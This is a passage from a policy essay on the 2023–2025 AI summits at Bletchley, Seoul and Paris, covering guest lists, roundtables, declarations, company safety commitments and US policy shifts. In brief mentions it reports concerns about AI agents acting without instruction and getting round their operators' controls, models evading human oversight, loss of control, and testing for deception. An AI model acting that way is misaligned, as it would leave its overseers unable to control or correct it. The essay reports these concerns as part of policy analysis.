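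The rules for government were closer to her examples. Under the draft, a federal department using AI in areas such as health, benefits or policing would have to assess the risks, consult the public and offer people a way to appeal. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation*, from May 2023, had promised the draft for that summer.

The White House issued the final rules in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced them in April 2025. The new version kept risk assessments and appeals for the most consequential uses, but dropped the specific duty to look for and reduce discrimination. Neither version applied to a private company's own decisions, so the rules might not have helped the man in Harris's first example if a private insurer ran his health plan.

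The AI Safety Institute changed the most. It began work in 2024 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, but did not mention discrimination.

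Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, described the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. That is true of the institute's stated purpose, but its list of risks had also come to resemble the misuse half of Sunak's agenda. Harris's idea that one body should both test for bioweapons and advise on biased algorithms had lasted about 19 months.

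The institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who wanted the testing to be independent.

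The centre still does technical work, almost all of it on the kinds of danger that Sunak put first. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions, developed with the company Scale AI, that measure how much a model helps a user with knowledge that could serve good or bad ends. The centre has also worked on loss of control, the subject Harris had left out of her speech. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the centre and two security agencies wrote voluntary guidance for developers whose AI agents act without instruction and get round their operators' controls.

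## Who was inside the summit, and how far did they discuss present harms?

Harris did not want governments to sideline researchers, rights advocates or trade unions. Judging by the official guest list, many researchers and a few rights advocates attended the Bletchley Park summit, but no trade unions did.

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, last updated the day before the summit opened, includes only organisations, not individuals. It has 46 bodies from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments besides the host, and seven multilateral organisations, such as the UN and the OECD. It may not match exactly who came. New Zealand is on the list but is not among the countries that the UK government recorded as represented in the Bletchley Declaration, while Chile is in the declaration but not on the list.

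### How the 46 bodies divide

The heading "academia and civil society" covered some unlikely members, including a British government agency that funds research and the research arm of an AI company. The table below groups universities, academies and scientific institutes together, whatever their staff study. It sorts campaigning and policy groups by the main subject of their work on AI before the summit, and puts everything else under "others". Daggers mark doubtful cases.

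| Group | Number | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and scientific institutes | 25 | Alan Turing Institute; Berkman Center (Harvard); Blavatnik School of Government; British Academy; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Columbia; ETH AI Center; Institute for Advanced Study; Liverpool John Moores; Mila; National University of Cordoba; National University of Singapore; Oxford Internet Institute; Responsible AI UK; Royal Society; Stanford Cyber Policy Institute; Stanford; Technology Innovation Institute†; Université de Montréal; University College Cork; Birmingham; California, Berkeley; Oxford; Southern California; Virginia |
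| Rights and fairness groups | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute; African Commission on Human and People's Rights†; AI Now Institute; Algorithmic Justice League; Centre for Democracy and Technology; Mozilla Foundation†; Real ML |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | 7 | Alignment Research Center; Centre for AI Safety; Centre for the Governance of AI; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Concordia AI†; Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy† |
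| Others | 7 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; Brookings Institution; Carnegie Endowment; Cohere for AI; Collective Intelligence Project†; Partnership on AI†; RAND Corporation† |

The African Commission belongs to the African Union, so it could count as a multilateral body. Mozilla campaigns for open technology as much as for fairness. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, also advises companies, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funds much besides AI. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi builds its own language models. The Collective Intelligence Project works on public involvement in AI, while the Partnership on AI and RAND have worked on both frontier risks and present harms.

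Without the doubtful cases, there are five rights groups and five catastrophic-risk groups, so Emran Mian, a senior official, was right about the specialists when he told MPs that the organisations did not all belong to one camp. Catastrophic-risk groups slightly outnumber rights groups if one also counts two bodies on the industry list: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Conjecture, a company whose chief executive had warned loudly of existential risk.

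The 25 academic bodies are harder to classify, since a university can send an expert in either subject. Bengio, for example, works at Mila and the Université de Montréal. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, works on technology and democracy.

### Who was missing

Before the government's list came out, Stephanie Hare wrote for RUSI that civil society would "not have a seat at the table", which turned out to be too strong. She also thought the summit needed labour unions, human rights or civil liberties groups, children's rights organisations, and environmental and climate groups. The list has a few human rights or civil liberties groups and none of the others. Hare pointed out that American senators had included such voices in the first of their own AI forums that autumn.

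Mozilla and the AI Now Institute are both on the attendee list and, according to the news site nen.press, both signed the open letter to Sunak. AI Now's presence contradicts Abby Burke's claim that the government had excluded "critical expert" voices, because it was one of the industry's sharpest critics. Burke was more accurate about people experiencing harm, since none of the 46 bodies is an association of app-based drivers, benefit claimants, tenants or migrants, although some of the rights groups work on their behalf.

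The government also left out campaigners worried about frontier risk. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported that protesters from Pause AI, which wants a temporary halt to training more powerful models, stood outside the front gate on the first day. The government seems to have favoured research and policy organisations in its invitations over groups that organise members or hold demonstrations, regardless of which risks those groups worried about.

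Clifford attributed the limit of about 100 guests partly to the small venue and spoke of "very tough decisions about invitations", according to *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* by the British technology news site UKTN. UKTN also reported that he would limit corporate places to companies "building the most powerful models", so that governments could scrutinise them.

The organisers applied neither limit strictly. About 150 people came, 50% more than planned. The corporate guests included Sony, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and the German defence start-up Helsing, none of them known for building the most powerful general-purpose models. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, and that 34 of the 40 were technology companies. The other six included trade bodies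 such as techUK, which represents technology companies, but the TUC, which represents workers across the economy, had no place at the summit.

Mian told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the invitations were a "judgment" about which countries, civil society organisations, academics, universities and companies should take part. He said the aim was to bring in expertise from all parts of the industry. Clifford went into more detail about companies and countries than about charities, and neither man gave a rule for choosing among civil society groups. If expertise was the test, a union could more easily have claimed to know how software manages a warehouse than to know about bioweapons, which may be why the choice of subject affected the guest list so much.

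### The events before the summit

The government's answer to complaints about the number of seats was that people could contribute beforehand. Donelan held a roundtable with a cross-section of civil society groups around the start of September. Officials then worked with four partners on events in October, and the UK government promised that the results would "feed directly into the summit planning":

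- 11 October, Alan Turing Institute: British strengths in AI safety and the chances for international collaboration
- 12 October, British Academy: possibilities of AI for the public good
- 17 October, techUK: opportunities, risks, and solutions that the technology sector already had
- 25 October, Royal Society: possible AI safety risks across the sciences

According to Tech Monitor, the department arranged the series to counter concerns that large technology companies would shape the agenda. This was an odd way to do so, since one of the four hosts was the technology industry's trade association. The British Academy describes its event as a private roundtable.

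The dates are a bigger problem because the UK government published the summit programme on 16 October, before the last two events. Those events could still have influenced what ministers said or how chairs ran their sessions, but they came too late to change the published list of subjects.

The UK government's summary of the wider series of 24 events is still useful evidence of what participants wanted. They broadly agreed with the focus on frontier risks but also raised dangers that did not come only from frontier AI, such as phishing scams, financial crime and autonomous weapons. Some argued for a "socio-technical" approach, studying how people and institutions use a system as well as how the software works. Others warned that complicated rules would favour the largest companies. Officials did not ask participants for evidence or check how many shared each view, so the summary shows that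 someone raised a subject but not how much support it had.

One suggestion from participants, a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risks, did resemble an outcome of the summit. Officials added that Britain would be well placed to lead the assessment. On 2 November, two days after officials last updated their summary, the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support such a report, though ministers may well have planned it already.

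### The narrower second day

Clifford told MPs that the organisers had decided early on to make the first day "broad and inclusive". The second day had a separate invitation list and two main tracks. Donelan chaired one track, for ministers from all the countries, which produced the agreement on the scientific report. Sunak chaired the other, for what Clifford called "like-minded countries only", where governments and companies agreed on testing.

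The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in that agreement as Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the European Union. Clifford counted nine developers taking part, compared with 40 industry bodies on the full list. Seven of the nine had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the organisers added Mistral, a French company that favours open models, and Elon Musk's xAI.

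China was in Donelan's track but not in Sunak's. Clifford said this did not reflect a disagreement, because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets, and because intrusive testing needed long-standing cooperation on security. This explanation is reasonable for China but works less well for Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, where people did use the American models. Security ties could explain their absence too, but then some countries affected by the models had no part in agreeing how to test them.

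Civil society had even less access. Donelan's track was for countries only. The UK government's Chair's Summary says representatives of civil society joined the leaders and developers that day but does not name them, and the agreement on testing lists only governments and companies. According to the UK government, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, also chaired a roundtable on priorities for the next five years.

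### Seven of the eight roundtables

The UK government published the chairs' summaries on the evening of the first day. They are the fullest public record of the closed discussions, but they do not attribute remarks or record votes. Half the chairs came from organisations listed under the academic and civil society heading, though none came from a group in the table's rights and fairness row.

François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. His group concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the discussion of sudden jumps in AI ability. Participants there worried that nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

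The group on loss of control, led by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, agreed that existing models posed no existential risk and that people might never build a system able to escape human control. But it thought there was too little evidence to rule out such a system, and that governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development.

The other four sessions were about what different groups should do. Donelan's session on developers concluded that company safety policies had to improve within "months, not years" and could not replace government standards and regulation. That conclusion was in tension with her own government's decision not to legislate yet. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI chaired the session on national policy, where participants wanted governments to address existing risks as well as emerging ones.

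Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group on international action, which listed three priorities for the following year. Two were about understanding and testing frontier models, and the third was about sharing AI's benefits in ways that would reduce inequality between countries. Clifford later said delegates had often asked where poorer countries fitted in when so few companies could afford to build the models.

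Scientists meeting under Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, thought that researchers should study the existing risks of current models and that companies should have to prove their products safe. They also warned about concentrated power and wanted to hear from the public. Present harms therefore came up in more than one session, though they were a secondary point in most of the others.

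### The roundtable on AI in society

Schaake chaired the fourth roundtable, the only one mainly about harm to society. Her group concluded, much as Harris was arguing in London that day, that known frontier AI posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The objection to Harris's use of "existential" applies here too, but the language shows that participants did not treat the subject as minor.

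According to Clifford, this was one of the sessions that opened with a demonstration by the new AI Safety Institute. Researchers varied the clues about social class in what a user told a model, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the clues suggested that the user was working class. Clifford thought it was a matter of "semantics" whether to call this a safety question, and said most observers in the room wanted developers to deal with it in the next generation of models.

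The demonstration is a good example of present harm from frontier AI. A teenager who mentions a parent's job might receive worse guidance without knowing what someone else would have been told, and he would have no formal decision to appeal. However, Mian told the MPs that much of the research presented at the summit had not yet been peer reviewed. The demonstration shows that a model could behave this way, but not how often it did so or how much it harmed anyone.

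Schaake's group wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, and to use public purchasing to set an example. It also asked for better tests that would cover effects on society and take account of where people use a model. These tests would follow whole tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions. For instance, a tester could watch a benefits officer use a chatbot to prepare a case, which might reveal errors that fixed questions would miss.

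The group also wanted governments to put a wide range of citizens, including young people, on advisory boards. But the British government had recently closed the expert advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. When Greg Clark asked why, Mian said he thought the members had reached the end of their terms, and Clark replied that it was normal to replace them.

This was a serious but limited discussion of present harms. The session's title restricted it to frontier AI, so most of the systems in the unions' complaints, such as loan scoring, police cameras and software that dismisses drivers, fell outside even this roundtable. Its published conclusions mention economic opportunities, but not unions or working conditions. The four risk discussions were also breakout sessions, so most delegates were presumably in other rooms during this one.

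Officials listed bias among the session's subjects in the programme of 16 October, but the word is missing from the description they published with the conclusions on 1 November. I don't read much into this, since the demonstration covered bias and the conclusions mention it.

### What the governments declared

The Bletchley Declaration addresses present harms more than the summit's critics might have expected. Its early paragraphs cover AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice before mentioning frontier AI. The governments recognised that human rights, fairness, accountability, privacy and the reduction of bias all needed attention. They called these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

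The governments then discussed the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control. They did not use the word "existential". Someone who read only these descriptions of risk could conclude that the governments had taken both present harms and frontier risk seriously.

The declaration's promises are less balanced. On rights and bias, the governments welcomed work in existing forums and resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks". On frontier AI, they set out an agenda to identify shared risks, build up scientific evidence, develop policies and testing tools, and support an international research network. They also agreed to meet again. This follows the division of work in the September scope document, but with warmer wording about the subjects left to others. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty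 and created no formal obligations, so even the frontier commitments depended on goodwill.

The British government alone wrote the Chair's Summary, which goes further on present harms. It reports that participants wanted governments to tackle existing risks with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as those at the frontier. They discussed biased training data, election interference, barriers facing women and minorities, and the danger of a few companies dominating the market. Yet the summary also describes misuse, loss of control and leaps in ability as "particularly pressing". Both statements may be accurate, because delegates disagreed about priorities, but they leave unclear which risks should come first.

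The summary also lists eight more ambitious ideas, which participants agreed only to return to at later summits. Several participants thought governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. Some suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before releasing them. Three of the eight ideas directly concern harm to people in everyday life: testing systems where people use them, protecting elections, and making sure that AI's benefits and protections reach everyone.

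### Which agenda each outcome served

The scientific report mainly served the frontier agenda. The UK government defined its subject as the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Each of the 28 countries would nominate an expert to advise Bengio, and officials asked for people without large commercial interests. Clifford cautiously compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. The report would summarise evidence but not recommend policy. A report on frontier AI can still cover bias and jobs, as the first edition did in 2024, but a bank's simple scoring model would fall outside its subject.

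Testing models before release also served the frontier agenda, mostly the part about misuse. The UK government said that governments and companies would test for "national security, safety and societal risks", and techUK's *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* also mentions harms to society. Clifford described the tests more narrowly, telling MPs they were for "the most extreme risks". The companies would let officials use the models but did not have to hand over the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Clifford admitted that the companies could also "renege" because the agreement was not law.

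Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how this differed from the access that three of the companies had promised in June. The November agreement did cover more companies and governments, and it had some practical effect. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test they had carried out on an Anthropic model before its release.

Of the summit's outcomes, the UK's AI Safety Institute had the best claim to serve both agendas. Sunak's government created it by making the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, with Ian Hogarth still as chairman. Mian said it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and a promise of the same level of funding until the end of the decade. Its stated remit covered risks from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control, and the class demonstration suggests that this breadth was more than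 rhetoric.

The institute's position in government favoured frontier risk, though, because it would examine powerful models before their release while other regulators dealt with how people used AI. Clark asked whether it would also advise those regulators, as Harris had promised the American institute would. Mian said it was too early to be certain. His example of a possible study was whether AI could make the whole financial system less stable, rather than how it might harm individuals, such as people refused a loan.

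The £80 million for AI in development served neither side of the dispute very directly. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners would work with innovators and institutions across Africa to support responsible AI. This addressed inequality between countries, one of the subjects of Schaake's roundtable, and was the clearest outcome for people outside the richest countries. But its purpose was mostly to spread the benefits of AI, and it was not a fund for people whom an AI system had already harmed.

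Ministers announced other funding. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement from the following week, lists £100 million for AI in the life sciences and £118 million for AI skills. It includes nothing for equality or employment regulators and no new way for people to challenge a decision. Present harms were therefore part of the discussion and the official texts, and a small part of the institute's work, but the summit produced no outcome specifically for them.

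### How it looked to the rights groups inside

Attending the summit did not satisfy the rights groups. On the first day, several of them issued the joint statement calling for regulation. The version in *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from CDT, an American digital rights group on the attendee list, lists automated systems that affect workers' pay and autonomy, decisions about social benefits, and biometric checks on migrants and in schools. These are largely the harms in the letter to Sunak. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) presented the statement as a call to regulate such harms "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models".

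Vidushi Marda of Real ML, who is based in Bangalore, told Perrigo that most of the civil society delegates were American or British. About three-quarters of the 46 bodies on the list were based in one of those two countries, and only one was African. She also said that most of the decisions that mattered were "pretty opaque to us", although she and the other delegates attended the summit. This criticism is more damaging than the complaint that civil society had too few places. Drafts of the declaration had leaked before she arrived, and governments and companies settled the testing agreement in a session with a separate guest list.

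Other delegates were happier. Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, thought Britain had done "something really phenomenal". Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was more measured, saying there had not been enough time to find much agreement on open-source models. After attending, the British Academy and the Royal Society joined two other national academies in asking governments to deal with immediate effects as well as existential risk, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*.

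Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, complained of "a complete industry capture of this conversation". The companies did have a privileged place on the second day, but there they mainly agreed to outside testing of their own products, which is weak evidence of capture. More specifically, she worried that the industry might accept regulation that protected its position, and a voluntary scheme with nine developers did little to rule that out.

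Kak also welcomed what seemed to be a late widening of the summit's scope. She said early signs had suggested it would be almost entirely about distant harms. The documents support her account. In late September officials left bias to other forums, but by 16 October they had put it on the programme. The open letter came two weeks later, so it can't have caused the change, but the groups that had pressed ministers over the summer for a broader summit may have contributed.

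## How did the Seoul and Paris summits change the framing?

The next two hosts widened the agenda beyond frontier risk. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to safety in May 2024, and France made safety part of one of five themes in February 2025. But much of what they added concerned growth, investment and sharing the benefits of AI, which was not the main thing the unions and rights groups had asked Sunak for.

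### Safety, innovation and inclusivity

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit by video on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. A month earlier, the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) had promised talks on innovation and on sharing AI's benefits equally, as well as on the safety of advanced models. Because Britain co-hosted the summit, this wider agenda was partly Sunak's.

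The hosts described the result slightly differently. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan called Seoul the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", while her Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-Ho, named safety, innovation and inclusion as goals of AI governance.

The hosts mostly used "inclusivity" to mean access to AI and its benefits, whereas the campaigners of 2023 would have meant giving the people affected by AI a say in decisions about it. The UK government defined it as "the equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits". Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, similarly wanted everyone to enjoy AI's benefits wherever they lived and whatever they earned. Neither definition does much for a woman whom a biased hiring tool has rejected, because cheaper access to AI would not fix that harm.

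The ministers' second session in Seoul came closer to the critics' concerns. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists energy use, effects on jobs, disinformation and "unethical bias" among the session's subjects. One of the two ministerial sessions was mainly about harm to society, compared with only one of the eight roundtables at Bletchley.

### What the Seoul Declaration added

The leaders of ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on the first day. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Korean presidential office considered it a step up from Bletchley because heads of state had agreed to it, while ministers had agreed to the Bletchley text. Far fewer countries agreed to the Seoul Declaration than to the Bletchley text.

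In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in full, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They supported linguistic and gender diversity and environmentally sustainable technology. They also promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) compared this promise with the demands in the open letter to Sunak, and nothing else in the declaration comes as close to them. But the leaders began the sentence containing the promise by recognising that AI will affect all states, so they may have been thinking of other governments at least as much as of unions.

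In an annex, the leaders said they wanted their AI safety institutes to work together as a network. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) counts this as one of the summit's two substantive results, the other being plans by Japan, South Korea and Canada to set up their own institutes. It also finds some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what made Bletchley distinctive.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed a longer statement. They called for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks", almost the phrase Harris had used in London. They went into detail about models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. They planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. One threshold might be the point at which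 a model could guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. Seoul was therefore more specific about frontier risk than Bletchley, even though the hosts had taken "safety" out of the summit's name.

None of the governments' Seoul texts contains the word "bias" or "discrimination". The omission is surprising, because the Bletchley Declaration had named bias and the ministers had it on their programme that day. Workers appear mostly as people to retrain, though the ministers hoped that AI would "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety". Seoul's texts contain less about the harms listed in the open letter than Bletchley's do.

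British ministers offered £8.5 million from the UK's AI Safety Institute for research on AI's wider risks to society, according to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu from China, and the best-known American developers. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), apply only to frontier AI, and their definition of it is close to the one Britain had used for Bletchley.

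Each company promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explaining how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model "at all".

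That last promise is strongly worded, but each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so a company could keep it by setting them high. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" civil society and the public take part in assessing risks. A company that consults nobody could meet this commitment by saying so.

There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four big developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing had not yet given the British institute access before release. Companies did better on the Seoul commitments. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).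 Most of the original sixteen had published a framework by the time the Paris summit closed, but several, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not.

Google, OpenAI, Samsung and others also adopted a Seoul AI Business Pledge at a forum alongside the ministers' meeting. The Korea Times (2024) reports that they agreed to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone could benefit equally from AI, which was also the hosts' idea of inclusivity.

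### Who took part in Seoul

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists nine participating bodies from academia and civil society, compared with 46 at Bletchley. Four of the nine are universities or scientific institutes. The others are the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems for bias and other faults. None is a trade union, and both Korean bodies are universities.

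Seoul's list was shorter, as expected for a smaller event, but the balance also changed. Bletchley had slightly more academic and civil society bodies than industry ones, while Seoul had 18 industry bodies and nine academic and civil society ones. The list may understate civil society's presence at the wider event, since the organisers also expected civil society at the forum.

Korean campaigners protested much as the British ones had. Minbyun, a group of human rights lawyers, and several other organisations issued the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The statement called the effort to protect people from AI's risks worthwhile but objected that leaving civil society out undermined the summit's claim to inclusion. In *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, a researcher at the Institute for the Future of Work, a London research body, also described civil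 society's presence as minimal and noted that companies had sent lawyers instead of chief executives.

The complaint that civil society was shut out continued with South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. A Korean campaigner interviewed in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026) said that the science ministry, which had co-hosted the ministers' session in Seoul, had excluded civil society from drafting the law and produced one centred on supporting industry.

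### Why South Korea widened the agenda

In his opening remarks, Yoon traced the wider agenda to speeches he had given abroad and to South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights of September 2023, which had five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opening Remarks* go back further, to his visit to Paris in June 2023. Both dates are earlier than the open letter of 30 October. Yoon thanked Sunak and did not mention any criticism of the first summit. He would presumably also have invited more of Bletchley's critics if he had widened the agenda to satisfy them.

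His officials spoke openly about the national interest. Park Sang-wook, the president's chief adviser on science and technology, expected the summit to help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. The science ministry was pleased that the ministers' statement included its plans for low-power chips (Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*). South Korea is one of the world's largest chipmakers, and the statement encourages companies to use "low-power AI chips".

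Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, gave balance as the reason. In The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024), he said participants would discuss AI's positive aspects as well as its risks. The unions had complained that participants at Bletchley worried about the wrong dangers, not that the summit was too gloomy.

In a joint article that week, Yoon and Sunak wrote that "significant gaps still remain" in the governance of AI. This is weak evidence the other way, since they could have been referring to subjects Bletchley had neglected but did not say which gaps they meant. Pressure more likely came from other governments than from campaigners, because delegates at Bletchley had kept asking where poorer countries fitted in, and the British hosts had left the question of sharing AI's benefits to a later summit.

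### From "Safety" to "Action"

By May 2024, France had chosen the name AI Action Summit, and French officials were telling CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. Donald Trump was not elected until November, so the change of American administration cannot explain the name or the plan to demote safety.

The final themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Public-interest AI means data, models and tools that anyone can use, often for needs that companies neglect, such as voice recordings in a language with too few speakers to attract a commercial developer. Safety came under trust, where delegates were to discuss the first full edition of Bengio's scientific report, published on 29 January 2025.

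The Paris summit's theme of work was a clear change from Bletchley. In 2023 Viscount Camrose had told the former head of the TUC that Bletchley was not about the labour market. Speakers on the opening day in Paris included Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. She warned that productivity gains could make AI "yet another engine of inequality".

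The preparations were more open too. In the autumn of 2024, an online consultation linked to the summit collected ideas from more than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 organisations. The consultation was far larger than the People's Panel in London, but its participants were self-selected and had no time to question experts. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a working group on governance met for seven months and included ten civil society organisations, seven technology companies and 29 states.

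More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. The organisers did far more than Britain or South Korea had to address the complaint that civil society was shut out, but it is harder to say what the additional participants could influence.

### The money and the statement

On the second day the French government launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million. Its other backers included the governments of Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, as well as philanthropies and companies.

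French President Emmanuel Macron announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data centre campus. Current AI's starting money was less than half a per cent of that total, though data centres cost far more than datasets and investors do not always spend what they pledge. In Paris, the European Commission also announced a €200 billion investment plan.

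Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission supported the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its six priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI sustainable "for people and the planet" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories also supported a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study its energy use. They mentioned "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between unions, employers and governments.

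A trade unionist could find more to like here than in the Bletchley Declaration, but the promises were weak. An observatory that counts the drivers who lose their accounts to fraud-detection software can't give them an appeal. Employers could also sign a separate, voluntary pledge, which Asians in Tech's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) reproduces.

On safety, the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep working on risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention biological weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready for Paris. The statement also does not use the words "bias" or "discrimination". Its general reference to human rights and gender equality is about as close as it comes to those subjects.

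### Why France changed the framing

Many of the French themes came from a commission on AI that the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up in September 2023, before Bletchley. The economist Philippe Aghion led it with Anne Bouverot, whom Macron later made his envoy for the summit. In March 2024 the commission called for heavy public investment to stop France falling behind, and for an international fund for AI in the public interest. Current AI is recognisably a version of that fund.

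The commission's membership probably explains the mixture. It included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun of Meta, but also Franca Salis-Madinier of the CFDT, one of France's largest union federations. French unions therefore had a say in the thinking behind the summit, independently of the British open letter. Martin Tisné, another member, had spent years at a philanthropic foundation funding work on data and rights, and later led the summit's programme on public-interest AI. If arguments from civil society changed the Paris agenda, they most plausibly did so through members like Salis-Madinier and Tisné.

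France's industrial ambition is easier to document. In May 2024, Macron described an AI "battle" over "talent, infrastructure, uses, investment, and governance", and CSIS inferred that safety might become a small part of governance. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect, and in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict EU rules for makers of foundation models. In his speech closing the first day of the Paris summit, Macron advertised French nuclear power to AI companies and urged the EU to "simplify regulation". Few signatories of the 2023 letter would have thought this met their demands.

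French organisers wanted to go beyond safety, so they broadly agreed with the critics that Bletchley had been narrow. But they do not appear to have cited the letter or the dispute over the guest list, and the statement they negotiated called the earlier summits "essential". French industrial aims explain the emphasis on investment well, but not the seats given to unions or the fund for public goods. A French tradition of social dialogue and the commission's advisers are better explanations for those.

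### Vance's speech and the refusals to sign

J. D. Vance, vice president in the new US administration, told leaders at the Paris summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fifteen months earlier his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had argued for a broader idea of safety. Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the future, and that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector just as it's taking off". He criticised European technology rules and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments, which most listeners took to mean China.

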